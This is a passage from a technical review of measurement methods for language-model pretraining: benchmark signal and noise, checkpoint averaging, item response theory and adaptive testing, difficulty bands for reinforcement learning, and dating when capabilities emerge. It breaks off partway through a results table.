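Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare accuracy with measures such as bits per byte. In one comparison, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise was 0.01 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU, so the signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14. A gap of the same size between two models is therefore much more convincing on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA.

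Heineman and colleagues estimated noise from the last checkpoints of a run because that requires no extra training. To test this method, they trained 20 models with 1B parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between neighboring checkpoints also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Variation between checkpoints can therefore be used to rank benchmarks by noisiness, but it can't replace an error bar computed across seeds, because two quantities can correlate closely and still differ in size.

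The full study covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The models include:

- 225 from DataDecide, at nine sizes
- 25 small models for fitting scaling laws, with 7B and 13B models as the targets to predict
- the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 at each of its four sizes
- 73 base models from other developers, and the 20 seed runs

Heineman and colleagues' main test used the decision that DataDecide had studied, choosing a dataset for a large model by comparing small ones. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that come out in the same order for small and large models. They used models of 60M to 750M weights to predict the order at 1B. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791) and accounted for about 63% of its variation. Neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to decision accuracy.

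That figure is slightly inflated, because the team compared over 20 measures of spread and kept the one that correlated best. The choice among the simple measures made little difference, though, and the relative standard deviation did almost as well. In a second test, scaling-law predictions of a 13B model's performance tended to have larger errors on benchmarks whose scores were noisier at the end of its training run (R = 0.653).

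Signal measures how far apart different models score, so a benchmark on which they all improve greatly but equally has low signal. HellaSwag, for example, has low signal and low noise, but it can still track learning well. For someone following one model through training, the natural signal is instead the rise in that model's score over the period being studied, which is then divided by the same noise.

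**Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark** was the first of the paper's three remedies. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by their ratio and found that a subset of 16 had a higher ratio than the full test. Using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and cutting a machine-written benchmark down to six topics raised it by 5 points. They selected the topics and measured the gains on the same family of models, so the gains might be smaller for other models. They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratio, but this is weak evidence because about seven would be expected there by chance.

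Averaging scores across neighboring checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised decision accuracy for the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell. Averaging also helped predict from a half-finished run which model would be ahead at the end. At almost every step, a running average that gave recent checkpoints more weight predicted this better than the latest score alone.

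Replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers had the largest effect. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, and decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. But the change sometimes made scaling-law predictions less accurate. The prediction error for SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

### How developers choose benchmarks

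Ettinger and colleagues applied the method to Olmo 3. They measured noise across the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal across ten outside models with similar compute. Based on the results, they replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could and dropped BoolQ.

CruxEval asks a model to predict a program's output or the input it received. The team considered this skill relevant and distinct, so they kept the benchmark, but they reported it separately because its noise would have dominated the average of the code benchmarks. For other code tests, they reduced the noise by letting the model make more attempts at each problem.

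Keeping a noisy benchmark outside the average is usually better than deleting it, at least when it measures something no other test covers. Selecting only for low noise would favor tests whose scores barely change during training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, therefore requires a benchmark's scores to be stable during pretraining and to rank models in much the same order as their results after post-training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) counts how often answers to individual questions flip between the last checkpoints. It also resamples the questions at random many times and counts the pairs of models whose score difference remains distinguishable from zero. The team kept 23 of 44 candidate tests, replacing MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP with cleaner variants.

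Some teams use "signal-to-noise ratio" for a different quantity, a benchmark's mean score divided by its standard deviation over the checkpoints. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses this definition for Portuguese models, and Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) use it for a Hindi model in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*. Under this definition, a test whose scores stay around a chance level of 25% with a standard deviation of one point has a ratio of 25, while a test whose scores rise steadily from 25% to 75% has a low ratio because the rise itself increases the standard deviation.

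The Tucano team reduces this problem by also requiring that scores rise with training. When it tested SmolLM3's checkpoints in Portuguese, only three sets of Brazilian exam questions met both conditions. On some benchmarks, the model needed at least 755B tokens of training to score clearly above the baseline.

### A gain that disappeared

The synthetic warm-up study shows how a single checkpoint can mislead. Earlier work had suggested that training on nested brackets teaches a model something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability.

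For a 500M model trained on SmolLM3's data mixture, the warm-up raised the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint, step 10,000. A team that tested only that checkpoint would have reported a clear success. But across six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the warm-up lowered the score by an average of 0.28 points, and the model with the warm-up was ahead at only two. The five checkpoints before the last must have averaged a loss of about 0.9 points.

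Like the gain, the loss is not evidence of a real effect. The difference had a standard deviation of 2.02 points across the six checkpoints, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.8 if the checkpoints are independent. The experiment therefore found no effect on grammar. An effect might still appear only once the learning rate has finished falling, since only the final checkpoint was taken at that point, but nothing else in the results points to one.

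BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, which puts the item error below 0.2 points, so nearly all of this variation came from the models, and more questions would not have helped. Much of it came from the categories on meaning, where the effect had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points across checkpoints, compared with 0.9 for syntax. In the longer run on web text, the warm-up's effect on BLiMP was −0.7 points at 84B tokens and −15.5 at 100B.

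Using a single checkpoint was unreliable for BLiMP, but not for the average of ten other benchmarks. Across 12 combinations of model size and data, the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average gave different directions for the BLiMP effect in six cases. For the average of the other benchmarks, the direction was the same in all 12 cases, and the two estimates differed by about half a point.

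Averaging checkpoints did not remove the need to train with several seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation across checkpoints. In the first 3B run on Marin's data, the gain on OpenBookQA was stable by this definition, averaging 1.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.4, but two more seeds gave gains of only 0.2 and 0.0. On HellaSwag, the gains were similar across all three seeds, at 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points.

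### A procedure

1. **Record the conditions.** For every checkpoint, note the tokens, the learning rate and the stage of the data. Compare checkpoints directly only if the last two match, or after giving each the same short period of falling learning rate.

2. **Choose the checkpoints.** Double the interval up to about 1B or 2B tokens and space them evenly afterwards. Twenty to thirty are enough for a first pass. Wherever a conclusion depends on one point of the curve, test five neighboring checkpoints. Five give only a rough estimate of the noise, with an error of about 35%. Twenty reduce that to about 16%.

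3. **Choose the number of items.** About 1,000 questions give a 95% interval of 3 points either way at 50% accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain between two checkpoints that disagree on a tenth of the questions, a paired test needs about 2,000. Picking questions to suit the model's current level can bring these numbers down.

4. **Repeat the training run if the claim is about a training method.** With three seeds, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. With five it shrinks to 1.2. Three seeds can therefore confirm only large effects. If there is only one run, as with most public models, the finding applies to that run.

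5. **Average when the score is changing slowly.** Over a plateau, averaging five checkpoints removes much of the drift. Around a sudden rise it smears the change over the whole window, so plot the individual scores there. Never average across a change in data or a drop in the learning rate.

6. **Report each kind of uncertainty separately.** Resample the questions to get an interval for the items, keeping both checkpoints' answers to a question together. Give the standard deviation across neighboring checkpoints next to it, and the spread across seeds if there is one. For the invented MMLU example, the result might read: "up 2.6 points between 2.5T and 4.2T tokens; 95% interval 1.0 to 4.2 from paired resampling of 1,425 questions; standard deviation between neighboring checkpoints 0.5 points; one training run."

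## Matching test questions to a model that is still improving

A question helps to compare checkpoints only if some of them might get it right and others wrong. Developers usually give every checkpoint the same questions, but a model changes so much during training that few questions stay useful from beginning to end. Most are too hard early on. The small PolyPythias models, for example, never rose above chance on ARC Challenge. Late in a run, most questions are too easy, so the score can level off while the model is still improving.

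### Item response theory

Schools have the same problem when weak and strong pupils take one exam. Item response theory (IRT), a standard tool of educational testing, places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on a single scale. Its two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

p = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. If strong models miss an item nearly as often as weak ones, a is low, and the answer key may be wrong.

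Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of ability. For this model it is:

information = a²p(1 − p)

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). The table applies this to an easy item with a = 1.5 and b = −2.

| Model's ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Such items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
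|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 0.56 | 45 |
| 0 | 95% | 0.10 | 246 |
| +2 | 99.8% | 0.006 | about 4,500 |

Mixing difficulties in a fixed test only partly helps. If a third of the items have difficulty −2, a third 0 and a third +2, then for a model with an ability of −2 or +2, 84% of the test's information about the model comes from the third of the items that match its ability.

IRT also changes the scoring. Accuracy weights every item equally, but IRT estimates the ability that best explains the whole pattern of right and wrong answers, so items with high discrimination count for more.

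### Choosing items for each checkpoint

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used IRT to follow models through pretraining. To estimate a and b for each question, they fitted a separate IRT model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 pretrained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, which can form clusters of near-copies, and all relatives of the models they planned to test.

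Their program then tests each checkpoint as follows:

1. Start from a default ability estimate and ask the question with the most information at that level. Every checkpoint gets the same first question.
2. Score the answer and re-estimate the ability from all answers so far.
3. Ask the unused question with the most information at the new estimate. This is usually a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake.
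4. Stop after a set number of questions and report the ability.

Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models with 2.8B to 65B parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each, for a total of 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. For comparison, they drew questions at random and scored the models' answers both by accuracy and by IRT.

They judged the results in three ways. For validity, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability, as with ARC Challenge and MMLU, and measured how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up the sizes of the changes between neighboring checkpoints and divided by the net change over the run. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint.

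| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Adaptive items, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
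| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

IRT scoring produced most of the gain in validity, and adaptive selection produced most of the reduction in variance. This helps settle an earlier dispute over IRT, in which Madaan and colleagues wrote of its "false promise" because it made scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed subsets of questions. One published 100-item selection had a variation of 30.5, higher than that of random items scored by accuracy. The noise disappeared when they chose questions to match the model's current level.

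The method also selected fewer mislabeled questions. On MMLU, a random set of 100 contained 0.75 on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. In the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions no longer rose consistently, but estimated ability kept rising. The number of questions can also vary, with each test ending once the ability estimate reaches a set precision. Under this rule, an earlier OLMo model needed about 20 HellaSwag questions at the start of training and over 80 midway.

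Hofmann and colleagues report that 500 adaptive items even outperformed accuracy on the full benchmarks, with a rank error of 8.3 against 9.1 and a variation of 4.9 against 23.8. The difference in variation is hard to trust, because random samples of 500 items had a variation of only 10.2, and a sample should not be steadier than the test it comes from. The variation measure divides by net change, which probably let a few runs that ended close to where they started dominate the average.

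### The limits of a fitted scale

All the item parameters were estimated from finished models. A half-trained 7B model and a finished 1B model might have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly, and the fitted difficulties would then be slightly wrong for every checkpoint. Low variance would not rule out this error. One remedy is to calibrate on the same family of systems being tested. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) does this by estimating difficulties from an AI agent's own earlier runs.

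The method also assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. Statistical models with two to five abilities per benchmark did not fit consistently better. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single ability for all six benchmarks, but the result was misleading. Amber, one of the six test models, becomes less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as pretraining goes on. The combined statistical model instead showed Amber's ability rising, because it gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend.

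A third problem is that the fit can't distinguish questions that were slightly too hard for all 102 models from questions that were far too hard, so it gives them all about the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all 102 soon reaches these questions, and the scale then stops working until someone refits it with newer models.

Guessing causes trouble at the other end. In the two-parameter formula, a weak model's chance of success falls toward zero, but on a question with four options it cannot fall much below 25%. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) therefore adds a guessing parameter, c:

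p = c + (1 − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5, raising c from 0 to 0.25 lowers the information from an item exactly at the model's level from 0.56 to 0.34, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Measuring early checkpoints, which guess most, therefore takes more multiple-choice questions than the two-parameter formula implies.

### Difficulty bands

A simpler approach needs no fitted model. The researcher has the checkpoint answer each question several times and keeps the questions it solves in, say, 20% to 80% of attempts. So far, researchers have used such ranges, called difficulty bands, mainly to choose problems for reinforcement learning.

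Researchers often trace the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" covers the problems that a learner can solve with suitable support but not alone. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain this concept and use it to guide the training of a very small model on a larger model's corrections. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw on it to limit the change in difficulty between lessons to 15% when a large model teaches a small one. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites it in support of choosing problems by pass rate.

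A pass-rate band only loosely matches Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, because it selects problems that a model sometimes solves without help. A closer test would be to give the model each problem with and without a hint, and keep the ones it solves only with the hint.

The mathematics gives a better reason for the band. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to favor. The chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is:

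1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 83% at a pass rate of 20% or 80%, and 8% at 1%. Bae and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much the model can learn from a problem, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The same term appears in Fisher information and is largest at 50%, so a problem with a pass rate near 50% is useful for both training and testing.

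IRT can also be used to calculate how much a model can improve before every item in a band is too easy. The probability of a correct answer is 20% where a(θ − b) = −1.39 and 80% where it is +1.39, so the band is 2.77/a wide, or about 1.85 units of ability when a = 1.5. After the model improves by that amount, it solves 80% of the time an item it used to solve 20% of the time, and every easier item in the original band is already above 80%.

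The faster a model's ability rises, the more often the band needs replacing. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that ability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. If that also holds within a single run, the band needs replacing each time compute grows by a fixed factor, which happens often early in the run and less often later.

For multiple-choice questions, the limits need to allow for guessing. With four options, a lower limit of 20% is below chance and would exclude almost no questions. Under the guessing formula above, the equivalent band is 40% to 85%.

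### Bands fixed at the start and bands recomputed during training

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a reinforcement learning run of a 1.5B model. At each of 14 checkpoints, the model answered every problem 32 times. Its average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems with pass rates between 37.5% and 62.5% at the start, only 56 were in that range at the end.

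Sampling error explains some of this turnover. A rough calculation suggests that, even with 32 answers, about a third of the problems in such a narrow band would fall outside it if the same checkpoint were measured again. But 79% left, so most of the change was probably real. The problems' difficulty ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and end. IRT would predict roughly this if the model's ability rose and the difficulties stayed the same.

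*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Measured pass rates became outdated within about 100 steps, while the relative order of similar problems held for hundreds. The method therefore updates 32 ability scores after every batch but changes its estimate of each problem's difficulty slowly. A gain on some algebra problems immediately raises the predicted pass rates of other problems that need the same skills, even if the model has not tried them recently.

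Such shortcuts matter because measuring pass rates takes a lot of computation. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the processor time and accuracy of three methods for a 1.5B model. Measuring every problem once before training took about 30 processor-hours, and the average error of the pass rates grew from 0.116 early in training to 0.151 late. Measuring again before each step took about 45 hours and kept the error near 0.05. The paper's own estimator, which shares results among similar problems, added 0.12 hours. Its error started much higher, at 0.290, but fell to 0.123 by the end.

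It is less clear how much stale bands harm training. Bae and colleagues trained a 3B model on mathematics problems and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. Plain GRPO, with no band, and a 20% to 80% band fixed in advance from the model's own pass rates both reached 26.3%. A band fixed in advance from a 7B model's pass rates reached 28.4%, and one recomputed at every step reached 29.8%. Nearly half of the 1.4-point lead over the better fixed band comes from one extra problem on AIME, a competition test that counts for a fifth of the average.

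The 7B model's band may have worked better because the 7B model found the problems easier, so its band contained harder ones that the smaller model could learn to solve as it improved. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a fixed set of the hardest problems stayed useful the longest and often beat the easiest set by more than 30 points. A fixed set can therefore work well in training if its problems start above the model's level.

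In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated problems at adjustable levels, such as lists of increasing length to sort, and raised the top level whenever the model got 90% right. With only the easiest levels, training stalled once the model had mastered them. With a range from 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable. The adaptive range also beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 when they trained four models on 256 kinds of problem. However, no adaptive range went above level 12, which means many levels in the fixed range were too hard, and a narrower range might have done better. The best practical argument for adapting the ranges automatically is that it would have been difficult to find a good one in advance for each of the 256 kinds of problem.

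Li and colleagues got a less favorable result for recomputing. Over three seeds, plain GRPO scored 64.4% on GSM8K, and a recomputed medium band scored 64.5%. Sorting all the problems from easy to hard once, before training, gave 65.2%. The best result, 65.9%, came from recomputing the band and moving it to harder problems, with pass rates of 25% to 50%. Moving it further, to 12.5% to 37.5%, lowered the score to 64.1%. These differences are small for three seeds, but they provide no evidence that recomputing a medium band helps on its own.

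*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) also found little effect from the exact choice of problems. Two similar difficulty rules removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal, yet the resulting models differed by less than a point, with five seeds per rule. The experiment was too small to show that the rules were equally good.

Some developers combine the approaches. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering problems once before training and again during it, and reports that the second filter still helped substantially. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes refiltering problems between major training stages, which takes less compute than doing so at every step.

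The evidence that fixed difficulty bands become outdated as a model improves is much stronger than the evidence that recomputing them produces a better model. Outdated bands are a bigger problem for testing than for training. GRPO can skip problems the model has mastered and learn from the rest, but a test made up of mastered problems cannot measure further progress.

### Keeping a common core

Fixed test sets still have advantages. Anyone can rerun the same questions, check the answers and recompute the score without trusting a fitted model. Fixed sets also allow paired comparisons between checkpoints. If adaptive selection gives two checkpoints different questions, the comparison depends on the fitted difficulties being right.

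Accuracy within a recomputed band also doesn't show improvement, because it always stays near the middle. A model that solves half the questions in its band at 1T tokens and half at 4T may have improved enormously. To measure that improvement, researchers have to convert the model's answers to an ability score or report how hard the questions have become. They should also choose the band from one set of attempts and score the model on another. Otherwise, some questions will enter the band because of lucky or unlucky attempts, and the same luck will affect the score.

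If a team has the resources to run the full benchmark at every checkpoint, it can keep the fixed set of questions and add IRT scoring. Hofmann and colleagues found that with 500 questions, IRT scores from randomly chosen questions were almost as valid as those from adaptively chosen ones, though much noisier.

With a smaller budget, a sensible design has two parts. Every checkpoint answers the same set of perhaps 200 questions, spread evenly from very easy to very hard, and the team reports plain accuracy on them. Each checkpoint then answers another 50 to 100 questions chosen for its level, and the team estimates ability from both sets of answers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a similar design, with a fixed set of calibrated questions and a program that writes new ones when a model's ability falls outside their range.

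We can also use the core questions to update the scale, which test designers call linking. Suppose the core questions had an average difficulty of 0.3 in the old fit and −0.1 in a new fit with stronger reference models. The questions are the same, so the zero point must have moved. Adding 0.4 to all the new difficulties and abilities puts the two fits on one scale if their units are the same size. The usual linking methods also correct for a difference in units.

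If the old and new tests have no questions in common, they can be linked by giving both to the same test takers, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. For a training run, this means keeping a few old checkpoints and testing them on the new questions too.

Linking can work even if some core questions change slightly in difficulty, and *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect every question's difficulty to stay exactly the same. But if one question becomes much easier while the rest barely change, it may have leaked into the training data, and the team should drop it from the link.

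## Dating the arrival of a capability

Once researchers have scored every checkpoint, they often want to know when the model learned the task. They report this as an emergence time, the point in training at which performance first meets a chosen standard. Researchers use several standards, and these can give emergence times that differ by a factor of ten for the same learning curve.

### Ways to define the date

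The simplest standard is an absolute threshold, a fixed score such as 50% accuracy:

emergence time = the first checkpoint whose score exceeds the threshold

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* applies this rule to 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or putting it in capitals. The rule tends to give dates that are too early, because noise needs to raise only one checkpoint's score above the threshold. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 48% for ten checkpoints, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The chance that at least one score exceeds 50% is 62%. If the rule requires two such scores in a row, the chance falls to 7%. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) requires two in a row when dating the ability to copy repeated sequences.

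A relative threshold is a fixed fraction of the model's own best score. The idea goes back to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021), which measured how well four models predicted 611 words at about 200 points in training. It counted a word as learned once the model's loss on it had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. This is loosely analogous to studies of children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which 50% of children produce it, though that 50% is a share of a population rather than of one learner's progress.

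A relative threshold depends on the model's best score, which nobody knows until the run ends and which an outlier can change. Howe gave up a "50% of the maximum" rule after a late outlier in one model's training broke it. A weak model can also pass the threshold while still being bad at the task. Under a 50% rule, a model whose accuracy peaks at 10% counts as having learned the task at 5%. The choice between absolute and relative thresholds also affects how similar the order of skills is across models.

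Some researchers only want to know when a score is reliably above chance, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds the chance level. On four-option questions, a model needs to score about 30% if the test has 320 questions but only about 26.5% if it has 3,200, so a larger test dates the capability earlier in the same model's training. Finding the chance level can also take work. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. When the model can see only four tokens, random attention often lands on the right one. A simulation put the cutoff at 72% of the head's attention for a four-token context and 16% for a 16-token context.

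The last common method fits a logistic curve to all the checkpoints:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is usually the logarithm of the training tokens, k is the slope and m is the midpoint, which serves as the date. A single odd checkpoint affects a fitted curve less, but the midpoint is still a relative threshold because it marks half of the model's own rise. Other methods date the start of the rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) plots performance against pretraining loss, fits a flat line that bends upward, and takes the bend as the start. The induction-head study fits three straight segments and takes the point where the first two meet.

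A logistic curve does not suit every skill. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found that learning curves for words tend to pause at the level a model could reach from word frequency alone, so it fits a curve with two steps.

### A threshold that reverses the order

Two invented skills both start at a score of zero, and their curves both have a slope of 4 on a log10 token axis. Skill A levels off at 0.6 and has its midpoint at 10.5, or 32 billion tokens. Skill B levels off at 1.0 and has its midpoint at 11, or 100 billion tokens.

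| Rule | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.50 | 80B | 100B |
| Score of 0.55 | 126B | 112B |
| Score of 0.80 | never | 222B |
| Half of own maximum (the midpoint) | 32B | 100B |
| 80% of own maximum | 70B | 222B |
| Start of the rise | 10B | 32B |

The last row gives the point where a straight line along the steepest part of the curve reaches zero. That point is 2/k before the midpoint, or half a power of ten in this case.

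At a threshold of 0.50, the model learns A first. At 0.55 it learns B first, and at 0.80 it never learns A. The order changes at about 0.54, where the curves cross at 109 billion tokens. The model was better at A before that point and better at B afterwards, so extra data would not settle which skill came first.

Measurement error makes this worse. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date:

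error in the date (in powers of ten) ≈ error in the score / slope of the curve at that point

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.55 is about 0.016. Skill A is close to its ceiling at that score and gains only 0.18 per tenfold increase in tokens, so an error of that size shifts its estimated date by about 22%, which is more than the 12% gap between the two dates.

### Gaps between checkpoints and abilities that never arrive

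Even without measurement error, researchers can date an ability only to within the gap between two checkpoints. If a model fails at 50 billion tokens and succeeds at 100 billion, it learned the task somewhere in between. With checkpoints every 50 billion tokens, skills A and B would tie at both 0.50 and 0.55.

Statisticians call an incomplete date like this censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) distinguishes three kinds:

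- Interval censoring: the event happened between two known times.
- Right censoring: it had not happened when observation stopped, so the true date is later, if there is one.
- Left censoring: it had already happened at the first observation.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) date a capability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it. They studied ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. To find the two checkpoints, they used binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run and then repeatedly halving the range that had to contain the change. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses the capability once it has it, which they confirmed for their tasks. After step 1,000, the midpoint is at most 500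 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, from the true date. With SmolLM3's public checkpoints, which are further apart, the error could be as large as 47 billion tokens.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make separate events look like one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B. Induction heads and heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text both appeared at 6 billion tokens, but the paper warns that these may be two transitions.

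At the smaller model sizes that Baherwani and colleagues tested, runs with certain seeds never learned to continue a repeated sequence. Leaving such runs out would make the ability seem to arrive earlier and more reliably than it does. A median arrival date can include them as long as more than half the runs succeed, whereas a mean needs a date for every run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* gives every unlearned task a date of 1,001 billion tokens in a run of 1,000 billion. This placeholder works for ranking tasks but would be meaningless in an average.

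Howe separates failed runs that ended too soon from those that could never have succeeded, and deliberately trained 15 of the second kind. Ten used training data without repetition, where copying doesn't help prediction, and five had only one layer, which is too few to form induction heads. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies to a public model, so "not by 4 trillion tokens" is safer to report than "never".

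The measured arrival time also depends on whether training is counted in steps or tokens. According to the formula fitted in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, doubling the batch size makes induction heads appear about 23% earlier in steps but about 55% later in tokens.

### How OLMo 2 learned to combine two rules

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, put several of these methods to work on one question: when does a model start combining rules from its prompt instead of copying a nearby example? Each prompt describes a tiny invented language in which endings carry meaning. In one example, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows each ending by itself and three of the four combinations:

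| Meaning | Made-up word | Full form |
|---|---|---|
| small one | gib | gib-il-um |
| small many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big many | wug | ? |

Combining the rules gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the second ending from the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so memorizing the language would not help.

The team used three scores: the log-probability margin m of the correct form over the copied one, text ranking among all four combinations (chance is 25%), and exact generation.

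To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, they blocked attention from the answer position to selected tokens, while leaving those tokens in the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the closest example's ending ("-um") moved m from −2.1 to +2.6, which reversed the model's preference. In Qwen3-8B, a model that combines the rules, blocking the requested value ("many") moved m from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect. They summarized the balance as:

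D = average of (|change in m from blocking the closest ending| − |change in m from blocking the requested value|)

A positive D means that the closest example has more control, and a negative D means that the requested value does.

For the scores, the team fitted a four-parameter logistic curve over log10 tokens and read off where it crossed a threshold. They refitted it on 300 random resamples of the questions to get a 95% interval, and counted a resample as censored if its curve leveled off below the threshold. For D, they reported the first gap between checkpoints in which it turned negative. These are the dates for OLMo 2 7B:

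| What the model does | Threshold | Date in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the right made-up word | 85% | 11B (10–12) |
| Gets the first ending right when asked for it alone | 70% | 76B (66–88) |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt | 50% | 224B (143–293) |
| Gets the second ending right when asked for it alone | 70% | 338B (254–480) |
| Answers mainly according to the requested value | D below 0 | between 336B and 630B |
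| Chooses the missing combination above chance | 25% | 1,464B (1,270–1,675) |
| Writes the missing combination | 15% | 3,586B (3,286–4,020) |

The model had the parts of the task by about 340 billion tokens but needed over a trillion more to choose the right combination more often than chance. Accuracy alone would not have shown the change in between. A model that copies will reliably pick a wrong option, so its accuracy starts below the 25% expected by chance, and rising to 25% is an improvement.

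The exact dates are less reliable than the order, partly because they depend on the thresholds, which fall from 85% to 15% down the table. At the end of the main pretraining stage, 3.9 trillion tokens in, the model wrote the missing combination for only 17% of prompts. With the 50% threshold the team used for shown combinations, this ability would not count as having arrived by then. The intervals are also too narrow. On 320 new prompts, the date for above-chance choice moved to 1.79 trillion tokens, outside the first interval. Nor do the intervals include variation between seeds. Howe's 30 small models, identical apart from the seed, learned to copy anywhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

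The interval in which control switched was more stable, recurring in 99.9% of resamples of the new prompts. However, it shifted to between 168 and 336 billion tokens in a later analysis that accounted for the size of m.

Yang and colleagues followed 17 series of checkpoints in all. Seven ended above chance:

| Series | First checkpoint with negative D | First checkpoint above chance | Fitted date for chance |
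|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 630B | 1.7T | 1.79T |
| OLMo 2 13B | 336B | 2.5T | 2.2T |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838B | 2.0T | 1.6T |
| Olmo 3 7B | 600B | 1.3T | 1.0T |
| Comma 7B | 545B | 818B | 660B |
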